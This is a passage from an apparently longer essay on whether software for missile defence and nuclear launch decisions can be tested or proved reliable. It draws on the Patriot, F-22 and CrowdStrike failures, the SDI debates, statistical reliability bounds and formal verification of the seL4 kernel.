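When Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the program predicted where the object would be next and searched only a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the program confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection. The computer counted time in tenths of a second from startup, then multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and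 the computer's 24-bit registers truncated it to a slightly lower value. The calculated time was therefore too low by about one part in a million, so the error in seconds grew the longer the battery ran.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

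After about 20 hours, the Scud would be outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

Robert Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that this explanation was missing a step. To track a missile, the program needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both clock readings are slow by one part in a million, so is the difference between them, and an error that small does no harm. Skeel learned that programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine when they adapted Patriot to fast missiles, but had not inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The program therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the answer. The failure came from an incomplete correction, like many that Yin and colleagues found in operating systems.

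On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Nobody did the one-line calculation showing that the shift would reach 50 per cent, enough for the system to lose a Scud, after 20 hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching a battery off and on again took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

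The Army could have caught the bug by leaving a battery running for a day and then testing it against a simulated Scud, and it did run an endurance test after the failure. Measuring code coverage would not have helped, because the faulty calculation ran every time a battery tracked a missile. The Army had no obvious reason to try a long run, since it had designed Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours and to shoot at aircraft less than half as fast as a Scud.

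Use in the field exposed the problem, as Parnas would have expected, but only because Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their batteries. American commanders had refused to, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down. Even with a correct range gate, Patriot might not have saved the barracks. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the Army's documents did not support its project manager's claim that Patriot had succeeded against 70 per cent of Iraq's Scuds.

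### The F-22s at the date line

Twelve US Air Force F-22 fighters left Hawaii for Japan on 10 February 2007, on the aircraft's first overseas deployment. Six of them had navigation failures on the way, according to Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch*, and the whole squadron turned back. In a CNN interview reproduced in *that deaf dumb and blind jet* (2007), a retired general said the jets lost their navigation, their fuel systems and some of their communications at the International Date Line. The pilots tried to reset the systems and couldn't, so they followed their refuelling tankers home. The general thought bad weather could have made the incident very serious.

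The Air Force never published the exact cause. Its own account, Johnson's *Raptors arrive at Kadena*, mentions only a software problem that affected navigation. Time reported that nothing in the aircraft's 1.7 million lines of code handled crossing the date line. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* suggested that the cause was the change in longitude, not the date.

The second explanation involves longitude, which rises to 180 degrees west and then continues as 180 degrees east. If a program stores western longitudes as negative numbers, an aircraft that flies one kilometre across the 180-degree line can go from −179.99 to 180. Subtracting one from the other gives almost 360 degrees, as if the aircraft had flown most of the way round the world.

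Whichever explanation is right, tests could have run all the code without revealing the fault. The subtraction would have run on every flight, and if the code for crossing the line was missing, coverage would not have measured it. This was perhaps the easiest to prevent of the failures discussed here, because the line is on every map and a single simulated flight across the Pacific would probably have exposed the problem.

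The bug was also easy to fix. Lockheed Martin, which made the F-22, had a fix within 48 hours, and the Air Force installed it on all 87 of the jets it then owned. The engineers had that time because the pilots were on a peacetime flight with tankers beside them. In a war, the same bug could have disabled half a squadron on its way to the fighting.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

On 19 July 2024 a small update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike's software monitors computers for signs of an attack. The company keeps its descriptions of attack methods in separate data files so it can send out new ones quickly without changing the program.

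Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* traces the crash to a new type of description that had 21 fields, when the code that supplied the data filled in only 20. This did no harm at first because every description had a wildcard in the 21st field, meaning "match anything", so the program never needed to look there. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more descriptions, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field, so the program tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. As CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains, the program had no check to stop it from reading past the end of the list, so it read whatever was in the next piece of memory and crashed the computer.

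The company had tested the new type of description, including with stress tests, but according to Sologic, a firm that analyses the causes of accidents, none of those tests put a specific value in the twenty-first field. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that CrowdStrike had not put its data updates through the same internal tests as changes to the program. Testing a specific value in that field, or loading the file on one ordinary computer before sending it to millions, would have exposed the bug.

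CrowdStrike wrote a check on the number of fields the same day and put it into use eight days later. The company has also added automated tests for every existing type of description, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

A defence system might well store its descriptions of enemy missiles and decoys in a similar way, and its owners would have to update them quickly if the enemy did something new. They would have to choose between sending an update with little testing and leaving the system unable to recognise the new threat while they tested the update. The Army faced a milder form of this choice in the Gulf War, when it changed Patriot's software six times and had to shut down each battery for at least an hour or two to install each change.

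It is easy, partly because of hindsight, to name a simple test that would have caught each of the Patriot, F-22 and CrowdStrike bugs. Still, these cases are evidence against the idea that rare conditions are untestable. No enemy chose the conditions to make the software fail, and the owners could have arranged them all themselves, since they involved only how long a battery ran, where an aircraft flew and what went into a field.

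### What missile-defence tests have covered

Safeguard, a missile defence that the US Army briefly operated in North Dakota in the 1970s, is the closest thing to a precedent for SDI. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that engineers tested its software by installing a version at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and firing missiles at it one or two at a time.

Trials of the prototype showed that Safeguard's designers had prepared it to detect and survive the wrong faults. They could correct this within a few weeks because they had built fault handling into the design from the start, although they had to change perhaps a tenth of the operational code. Testing only against the original list of faults would not have revealed the mistake.

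One or two missiles also put very little load on a system meant for many. The Eastport Study Group, which thought SDI's software was feasible, warned that complex systems can appear to work perfectly under a light load and then fail under a heavier one, because the heavier load creates unexpected combinations of delays and faults. The group accepted that the system could never be tested at full scale short of war.

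The United States relies on a few dozen ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles. The Missile Defense Agency has attempted about twenty intercepts with them since 1999, and slightly more than half have succeeded. It first tried to hit a target with intercontinental range in 2017, and first fired two interceptors at one target in 2019. The Pentagon's testing office has judged that the system can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. In these tests, the agency itself chose the target and what decoys it would carry.

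The failures in that record also show the value of real tests. In December 2004 an interceptor shut itself down in its silo because its software tolerated too few missed messages between two of its components. The engineers who set that limit had thought it was reasonable, and a simulation that assumed perfect communication inside the interceptor would not have shown that it was too low.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a much larger system, which he later named Golden Dome. It would defend the whole country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, partly with interceptors in orbit. According to press reports in 2025, the Pentagon planned the first major test for late 2028, with several sensors and weapons working together against multiple targets. That test would be more demanding than the Safeguard tests, but still a tiny fraction of the size of the attack that Fletcher's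 team considered. The Pentagon has asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the testing office that would normally judge the result.

Military projects have also not always made good use of the tests they could run. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* found that some had tested software against inaccurate models and that others had not tested the whole system together.

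### McCarthy on emergencies that nobody stages

McCarthy thought that Parnas and his supporters had mistaken a difficulty for an impossibility. In *Computing for SDI* he argued that many existing programs already contain code for emergencies that are too dangerous or expensive to stage, and that programmers know how to make such code reliable. He mentioned two methods, mathematical proof and testing in simulated environments "even more demanding than the real world is expected to be". If these methods were not yet good enough, he wrote, computer scientists could improve them while others developed the weapons.

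He was right that no law of computer science rules this out. Software that shuts down a nuclear reactor has to work in accidents that no operator would cause just to test it, and engineers do not consider it worthless. But they know the physics of the reactor and can test the sensors and control rods separately. Defence software also has to work against an attacker who can study it and choose an attack that it will miss.

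A simulator can easily be harsher than reality in ways that somebody has thought of. It can send ten times as many missiles as any enemy owns, fill the sensors with noise and destroy half the satellites. Such tests are good at finding bugs that appear under heavy load, but they can miss bugs that depend on other conditions. An hour-long simulation with a thousand Scuds would not have revealed the bug in Patriot's clock, because after an hour the range gate had moved only seven metres. Simulating one Scud after the system had run for a day would have revealed it.

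The Office of Technology Assessment also pointed out that testers have to show a simulator is correct before they can rely on it, which may be as hard as checking the original program if the simulator itself depends on software. The Eastport Study Group wanted several teams to build separate simulators and compare them. That would catch programming mistakes in any one simulator, but all the teams would probably rely on the same intelligence about Soviet decoys, so the comparison could miss errors in that intelligence.

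McCarthy's main example was the telephone network. According to a proposed addition to *Computing for SDI*, AT&T's electronic switching program was about as long as the ten million instructions predicted for SDI and even more complex, yet it "worked when it was turned on" though it had never been tested end to end. McCarthy's later *Statement on SDI* still called the program a success, but gave its length as nearly 50 million lines and no longer mentioned the lack of an end-to-end test.

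People who designed and maintained the switching systems at AT&T's Bell Laboratories gave a different account in a letter to Congress, which the Office of Technology Assessment quoted. They wrote that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, despite rigorous tests. They estimated that the network's software had about one error in every thousand lines when it first went into use. At that rate, a new program of ten million lines would start with about 10,000 errors. Telephone engineers could correct such errors over time because they could reroute calls around a broken switching centre while they repaired it.

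A failure of the network in 1990 was even more damaging to McCarthy's example, because the bug was in code that handled recovery from a fault, the sort of emergency code that McCarthy had said engineers knew how to make reliable. On 15 January a long-distance switch in New York had a minor fault, reset itself and sent messages to neighbouring switches to show that it was working again. The bug, in recently installed software, made those switches reset when the messages arrived too close together. As they recovered, they sent messages that made other switches reset too, which disrupted much of AT&T's long-distance service for about nine hours.

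Such code does not always fail. AT&T's network had handled many earlier faults without trouble, and its engineers found and removed the bug. But they did not learn that the emergency code was wrong until a real emergency came, and SDI's engineers would have had to find such a bug before an attack.

McCarthy wrote that the programs would have to adapt to uncertainty about enemy weapons, and noted that the attacker's decoys and jammers would also depend on software that was hard to debug. The second point is sound, because the Soviet Union could not have rehearsed its attack against the real shield any more than the United States could have rehearsed its defence. This gives an attacker reason to hesitate, but it gives the defender no evidence that its own software works. An attacker can also test decoys against its own radars in peacetime and keep the results secret.

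### Judging the whole from its parts

The Eastport Study Group accepted more of Parnas's case than McCarthy did. Its members wanted to change the design of the shield until its software became easy enough to write and test, and they did not expect better programming methods to make up for a badly organised system.

The panel criticised the contractors who had presented early designs to it for planning the sensors and weapons first and leaving the software for later. Most of those designs gave every part of the system a shared picture of the whole battle. The panel instead proposed small battle groups of a few satellites each, which would track and shoot at nearby missiles and send only summaries to the level above. It compared this to an army, in which the commander-in-chief does not direct every soldier.

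Loose coordination can waste shots, because two satellites may shoot at the same missile. Preliminary simulations for the panel suggested that, if each satellite chose its own targets while the missiles' engines were burning, the defence would need only about 20 per cent more shots to destroy as many missiles as a perfectly coordinated one. The panel thought simpler software was well worth the extra shots. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) repeated the figure in support of SDI, but the Office of Technology Assessment noted that nobody had released the analysis behind it. The Office also warned that a satellite which gets less information from its neighbours has to work out more for itself, which may make each satellite's software more complex.

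The main supposed advantage was that engineers could test each group separately and infer how the whole system would perform, if the groups really worked independently. The panel pointed out that the United States already reasons this way about its nuclear missiles. If a missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners assume that about 80 per cent of such missiles would do so in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's.

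The inference is strong if battle groups fail independently. If a shield has 100 groups, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, the chance that fewer than 70 would work is then only about 0.6 per cent. But suppose all 100 groups run software that mistakes one kind of decoy for a warhead, and no test has ever used that decoy. Every group could pass every test, and an enemy who found the decoy could still defeat them all at once, even if the groups were independent in every other way.

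The panel proposed that different companies build different groups, each with its own hardware and software. As with N-version programming, that would help against many bugs but not against mistakes the companies shared, and all of them would have to guess what the enemy's decoys would be like. The AT&T failure suggests another limit, because its switches could each work alone but still spread the fault through the messages they exchanged.

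The panel could not remove all the coordination either. In midcourse, the defence would have to predict where warheads were heading and shoot first at those that threatened to overwhelm a single area. This would require information from many groups, and the panel admitted that it would be difficult to test directly, so engineers would have to rely on simulation. The panel also gave the question of how far to consider attacks on the defence system itself as an example of something beyond its expertise, although Parnas considered it one of the central problems.

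To test the parts that needed coordination, the panel recommended feeding simulated data into the sensors of the deployed system, so that the real software would fight an imaginary battle. The Heritage Foundation went further, arguing that such exercises would test the software under realistic conditions because a computer cannot tell a simulated attack from a real one. The software would respond as if the attack were real, but the test would be only as realistic as the simulated data, and engineers would have to invent the enemy's actions.

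The Eastport design answers part of Parnas's objection. It would make ordinary bugs easier to find, limit the damage from lost satellites and let engineers learn a good deal about the system from small tests. It would help much less against an enemy looking for a weakness that all the parts share, because the owner's own tests do not predict what will happen in an attack that the enemy designs.

The design also leaves out the decision that matters most for complete authority, which is whether a war has started. A battle group can decide by itself which missile to shoot at, but the panel kept tight central coordination for command and wanted an overall assessment of the situation at the top. The reasoning that lets engineers judge the whole from its parts does not extend to this decision, because a country has only one such decision-maker and nobody can test it as one of a hundred similar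 groups.

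## How much failure-free testing would justify confidence

Engineers cannot test a program in every situation it might encounter, but they can test it in a random sample of them and estimate how often it will fail in the rest, much as pollsters estimate an election result from a thousand voters. The same mathematics shows how many tests a program must pass to support a claim about its reliability.

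### The rule of three

Suppose a program has a probability p of failing on each test, and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3. After n tests without a failure, the owner can claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 3/n.

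A program must therefore pass about 3,000 tests in a row to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000. For a system that runs continuously, the failure-free time required is 3 divided by the failure rate. The limit on false launches worked out earlier was 2 in 100,000 a year, so the system would have to run for 150,000 years without a false launch.

Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that a program worse than the claimed limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). This is different from a 95 per cent chance that this particular program is good enough, which also depends on how good it was likely to be before testing.

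The rule can also reject good programs. A program that fails on average once in 2,000 tests has half the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which deals with testing AI systems, therefore sets the number of tests to limit both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one, which requires more tests. If a program fails once and its makers don't change it, they need about 4,700 tests in total to support the same claim. If they fix the bug, the program is new and the old tests no longer count in full.

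When reliability is measured by the probability of failure on demand, each test of a defence system is a whole attack. Even to support a claim that the system would respond properly nine times in ten, it would have to handle 29 realistic attacks in a row without a failure.

### Thousands of copies, or one

The 150,000 years do not have to be consecutive. Running 15,000 separate copies of a system for ten years each provides the same amount of evidence, and makers of widely used products collect evidence this way. The American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until January 1990, when newly installed software without such a record caused the outage described earlier.

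Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what parallel testing could do for an aircraft control system. In their model, a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with the same small probability p, so its chance of failing within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or very nearly 1 − e^(−Kpt). They took a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers would have to wait this long, on average, to see one failure:

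| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate, and Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies. They also considered whether correcting bugs during the tests would shorten the wait. They took failure data from six experimental programs and assumed that each correction would keep cutting the failure rate by the same fraction. On that assumption, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

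Even airlines fly too little to prove a rate of one failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure in thirty years, which implies about 100 million hours of flying. The rule of three requires 3 billion failure-free hours, so thirty such fleets would have to fly for thirty years without a failure.

A country has only one national defence. It could run thousands of copies of the program in a laboratory, but if they all received the same live sensor data, they would make the same decisions and the extra copies would add no evidence. It could also replay old sensor recordings, but sixty years of them without a false launch would support an upper limit of only about 5 per cent a year on the chance of one, which is about 2,500 times too high. For further testing, each copy would need different, simulated data.

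Simulation can be fast when a system receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at a tenth of a second per test input, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a day needs only about 16 months. At that speed, a program that made one launch decision a day could be tested over 150,000 simulated years in about nine weeks. Butler and Finelli warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking the answers takes time too. A warning system also receives data continuously, so simulating one day would take a lot of work.

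Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very extensive simulated testing is now feasible. They think the main doubts are now about the test equipment and the test oracle, the program or person that decides whether each answer is right. To test a defence system, someone would have to specify for the oracle when a launch would be a mistake.

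### An even chance of running as long again

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini told general readers in *The Risks of Software* (Scientific American, 1992) that uncertainty about reliability may mean giving computers a smaller role in critical systems. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), they calculated the chance that a system that has never failed will go on working.

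They used Bayes' theorem, which combines evidence with a prior, meaning what the observer believed beforehand. Their first observer considers every failure rate λ equally plausible. After the system has run for t₀ hours without failure, this observer's probability density for λ is t₀ × e^(−λt₀), so high rates have become unlikely. A system with rate λ survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over all the rates gives

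chance of surviving t more hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of running for another year. It has a 95 per cent chance of running for another 19 days. To have a 99.9 per cent chance of fifty years without a false launch, it would first have to run for about 50,000 years without one. The rule of three gave 150,000 years, but the two methods measure slightly different things, and Littlewood and Strigini expected them to agree only to within a factor of ten.

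They admitted that this prior was unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. So they considered an observer who wants to conclude, after a failure-free 1,000-hour test, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours. One prior that allows this conclusion gives the system a 45.8 per cent chance of lasting that long before the test begins. The test raises the figure by about four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

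The owner of a defence system can reasonably be very confident in it after a short failure-free test only if they already had good reasons to be almost as confident before the test.

A record of earlier successes is one possible reason for confidence. If a company has used the same methods on n systems and all were reliable enough, an observer who started with no opinion should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92 per cent. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends a similar estimate for component failures, starting from a probability of one half and moving towards the observed data. But nobody has ten earlier national defence systems, and it would take another 150,000 years of running to show that each one had been reliable enough.

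### The frequencies of a war that has not happened

All these calculations assume that testers draw their tests from the operational profile, with each kind of input appearing as often as it will in use. A telephone company can get its profile by counting calls. The peacetime profile of a warning system is also partly known, because its sensors have recorded satellites, test launches and the rising moon for decades, but there are no such records for a nuclear war.

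An error in the profile can invalidate the result. Suppose a program passes 3,000 simulated attacks, and the profile puts a certain kind of decoy in one attack in 1,000, so only about three tests include it. Three successes support, at 95 per cent confidence, only the claim that the program fails on less than 63 per cent of attacks with that decoy. If the enemy uses the decoy in every attack, the owner can claim only that bound, instead of the 0.1 per cent suggested by the full set of tests.

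*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes a partial remedy. Testers sort their tests into classes and weight the results so that each class counts in proportion to its expected share in use. The owner in the example could do this after learning about the enemy's plans, and would see that three tests were too few. But weighting cannot account for a decoy that nobody has thought of, because no test contains it.

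Even without an enemy, software's reliability in one setting is a poor guide to its reliability in another. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability at one site from its reliability at another.

Independence between tests is another assumption that can fail. Salako and Zhao used a model in which each failure has some probability of being followed immediately by another. If that probability is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 30,000 successful tests instead of 3,000. In the extreme case, the system either always works or always fails, and thousands of tests provide no more evidence than one. Something like this happened to the Patriot battery at Dhahran, whose clock error would have displaced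 the range gate for every incoming Scud. Salako and Zhao applied their method to a nuclear protection system and found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

Operating records can also be unreliable. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) derives the lowest confidence an assessor could justifiably have that the combined probability of false positives and false negatives is within a given limit, even without knowing which kind of error occurred. Such methods would suit the patchy records of missile warning. They help an assessor be properly cautious about past data but cannot supply data about a future attack.

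### Adding other evidence

Besides testing a critical system, engineers review its design, analyse its code and consider its makers' track record. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that all this should count. They calculated that a good development record followed by a long successful test gives a better result than either alone, but not a dramatically better one.

Engineers often cannot say exactly how likely they think each possible failure rate is. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them state only what their evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that a program fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. They then calculate the worst result that any prior distribution consistent with that statement could give. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives general formulas for the worst-case chance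 that software will handle its next m demands correctly after k successes and r failures.

The same approach shows how much prior belief a defence system would need. Suppose an assessor has confidence c that the program contains no bug which could cause a false launch, and assumes the worst about the failure rate λ if it does. After t₀ years without a false launch, the risk over the next t years is the largest value, over all λ, of

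(1 − c) × e^(−λt₀) × (1 − e^(−λt)) / (c + (1 − c) × e^(−λt₀)).

For a risk of 1 in 1,000 over fifty years, this gives:

| Belief before testing | Failure-free years needed |
|---|---|
| Every failure rate equally plausible | 50,000 |
| 90% sure there is no such bug | 1,900 |
| 99% sure | 160 |
| 99.9% sure | 0 |

The first row comes from the Littlewood and Strigini formula. The last row requires no testing, because a 1 in 1,000 chance that a dangerous bug exists already meets the target. Prior confidence that the software has no dangerous bug greatly reduces the testing needed, but someone who is 99 per cent sure still needs more than a lifetime of it. These figures assume that the test conditions are representative of real use, including crises.

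How cautious a conservative result is depends on its assumptions. Salako and Muhammad point out that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another, and that small departures from independence can change the answer a lot.

Code analysis can also replace some of the tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines reasoning about a program's paths with random sampling to give an upper limit on the failure rate at a stated level of confidence. If analysis shows that a program handles 99 per cent of its expected inputs correctly, testers need to sample only the remaining 1 per cent. About 30 successful tests there would support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 1,000 as strongly as 3,000 successful tests of the whole program. However, testers still have to know what share of real inputs falls into each part.

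### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

A more ambitious reply came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its reactor has two protection systems, or channels, either of which can shut it down. The primary channel contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody claimed it had no bugs. The secondary channel is hardwired, does much less and does not depend on software. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) asked how engineers could use the possibility that such a simple channel is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs.

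Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The reactor is in danger only if both channels fail, and the simple one can fail only if it is imperfect. Whether it is imperfect is fixed before any demand arrives, so once both probabilities are known, the complex channel's failure on a demand is independent of the simple channel's imperfection. Even if an imperfect simple channel failed every time the complex one did, the system's failure probability would be at most pA × pB. If pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, this upper limit is 1 in 100,000.

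This avoids the mistake of assuming that two channels fail independently, but an assessor does not know either probability exactly and may have the same reasons to doubt both. Suppose each probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or practically zero, and both always have the same value. The expected failure probability is then at most 1 in 20,000, twice what the assessor would get by multiplying the two averages. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later addressed the problem of these linked beliefs in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

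Engineers also need to justify their value of pB. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes basing it on the operating record of similar earlier systems. This method suits reactor protection better than a national defence system without a predecessor.

A defence system could borrow the idea by adding a simple check that blocks any launch until sensors have detected a nuclear explosion on the country's soil. If the main program ordered a launch on 1 false alarm in 1,000, and the check had a 10 per cent chance of being imperfect, at most 1 false alarm in 10,000 would lead to a launch. This is probably the most promising design for preventing false launches. Perimeter reportedly made a similar check before passing the decision to its officers.

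But the check would stop the country from responding before the first warhead landed, and the whole check, including its sensors, would have to be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby define perfection by what the system ought to do, even where the written requirements are wrong, and a terrorist's bomb or an accident at a weapons depot could satisfy the check without any attack by another country. No equally simple rule can recognise every real attack, so the method offers much less protection against failure on demand.

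### Failure rates that engineers have supported

The primary protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station had to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, and engineers produced statistical estimates of its reliability in the 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini reported a British nuclear guideline that nobody could assume safety-critical software had a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. The target for Sizewell B's two protection systems together was 1 in 10 million. Under the two-channel formula, meeting that target would require 99.99 per cent confidence that the simple channel was perfect. A later British reactor proposal required 1 in a billion, which Littlewood and Strigini found discouraging because methods of checking had not improved enough to support the stricter target.

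Britain's Ministry of Defence has sponsored research on the same question. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that even a rough figure is useful, because engineers who assume that software practically never fails will improve the wrong parts. Suppose a program and its mechanical backup each fail once in 100 uses, and another part fails once in 100,000. If the program and backup fail independently, they fail together once in 10,000 uses, so they are a bigger risk than the other part. An engineer who assumed the program was perfect would work on the other part instead.

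Ashmore's team ran 320 tests a second on one processor core while testing a control algorithm already in service. At that speed, the 4.61 million tests needed to support a failure probability of 1 in a million with 99 per cent confidence would take about four hours. In less than a day, a computer with 32 cores could test every possible input to a small program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values. These results are evidence that software reliability can sometimes be measured. But Ashmore assumed that the requirements were right and that the tests matched real use. Ashmore also thought the 4.61 million hours of testing needed for a similar claim about real-time software were barely plausible.

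According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, but describes very high reliability as extremely difficult to demonstrate. Engineers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. In 2011 they replied that they had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

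On that view, the numbers alone do not rule out software with complete authority. By the earlier calculation, a machine judging American false alarms would meet the target if it wrongly launched on no more than 1 in 10,000 of them. That is the best figure the British nuclear guideline would have allowed. To support it by testing, engineers would need about 30,000 false alarms typical of future ones. A reactor's designers can generate realistic emergencies from the physics of the plant, but nobody has a comparable theory of false alarms. The five described earlier had four different causes.

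## Mathematical proof that a program is correct

Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually checked by machine, that a program meets its specification. It covers every input the specification allows, including those nobody has tested. The idea is almost as old as the modern computer. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) credits Alan Turing with a proof of a small program in 1948, and John von Neumann with another.

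### A proof in three steps

Boyer and Moore, in *Program Verification*, explain the usual method with a program that calculates factorials. The factorial of 4, written 4!, is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24, and mathematicians define 0! as 1. The specification is that, given a whole number K that is not negative, the program must finish with A equal to K!. The program works like this:

1. Set A to 1 and N to K.
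2. If N is 0, stop and give A as the answer.
3. Otherwise multiply A by N, subtract 1 from N, and go back to step 2.

The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches step 2. Here the invariant is A × N! = K!.

- At the start, A is 1 and N is K, so the invariant is 1 × K! = K!, which is true.
- Each pass through step 3 keeps it true. The new A is A × N and the new N is N − 1, and A × N × (N − 1)! equals A × N!.
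- When the program stops, N is 0. The invariant is then A × 0! = K!, so A is K!.

The program always stops, because N falls by one on each pass until it reaches 0. This short argument covers infinitely many inputs without anyone having to run the program.

That makes proof the most direct answer to premise 3, that nobody can verify logic that rarely runs. A proof covers code that runs once a century just as it covers code that runs every second, and it needs no operational profile. An engineer who tried to prove that Patriot's range gate always stayed within 50 metres of the right place would have failed, because the error grows with running time, which would have been a variable in the proof. An attempt to prove that CrowdStrike's program never read past the end of a list would also have failed. McCarthy, who expected proof to make emergency code reliable, wrote in *Expanding the Role of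 Verification in Computer Science Education* (1978) that it was "a continuing disgrace" that programmers still debugged their programs.

The factorial proof, however, is about whole numbers of any size. On a computer that stores whole numbers in 32 binary digits, the program gets 13! wrong, because the answer is over 6 billion and does not fit. A proof can account for such limits, but only if somebody remembers to include them.

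### Parnas's objections

One of Parnas's eight essays explained why he did not expect proofs to make the SDI software reliable. The proofs he had seen dealt with easily defined mathematical tasks in programs of well under 500 lines. Nobody had a specification for the SDI software, and even if someone wrote one, nobody could prove that it described what people wanted. Long proofs that only their author reads tend to contain errors. The most practical methods worked only for programs that do one thing at a time. In twenty years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and that attempt made "extremely unrealistic assumptions".

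His figure of 500 lines was low even then. At about the same time, Boyer and Moore described a verified program of more than 4,200 lines that connected computers to a network. To verify it, a computer had proved some 2,600 conditions like the three above. But this hardly affects his conclusion, since the usual estimate for SDI was ten million lines. Boyer and Moore also agreed with him about specifications. They wrote that researchers had almost ignored programs that control equipment in real time, and that a major problem was how to specify the "non-digital world" around these programs.

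### A verified operating-system kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every other program on the computer. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof of correctness for a small but complete kernel with 8,700 lines of the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code.

The researchers wrote an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour, a more detailed one based on a working prototype, and the C program itself. They then proved that the C program can do only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one does. Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants. The proof assumes nothing about what other programs on the computer do, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If its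 assumptions hold, the kernel can never crash or get stuck in an endless loop.

Before the final stage of the proof began, students' use of the kernel and work on adapting it to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code. The proof exposed another 144. Many were simple mistakes, such as typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let in an attacker. For example, the hardware used a special value to signal that no device needed attention, and the programmers had checked for the wrong value in one place.

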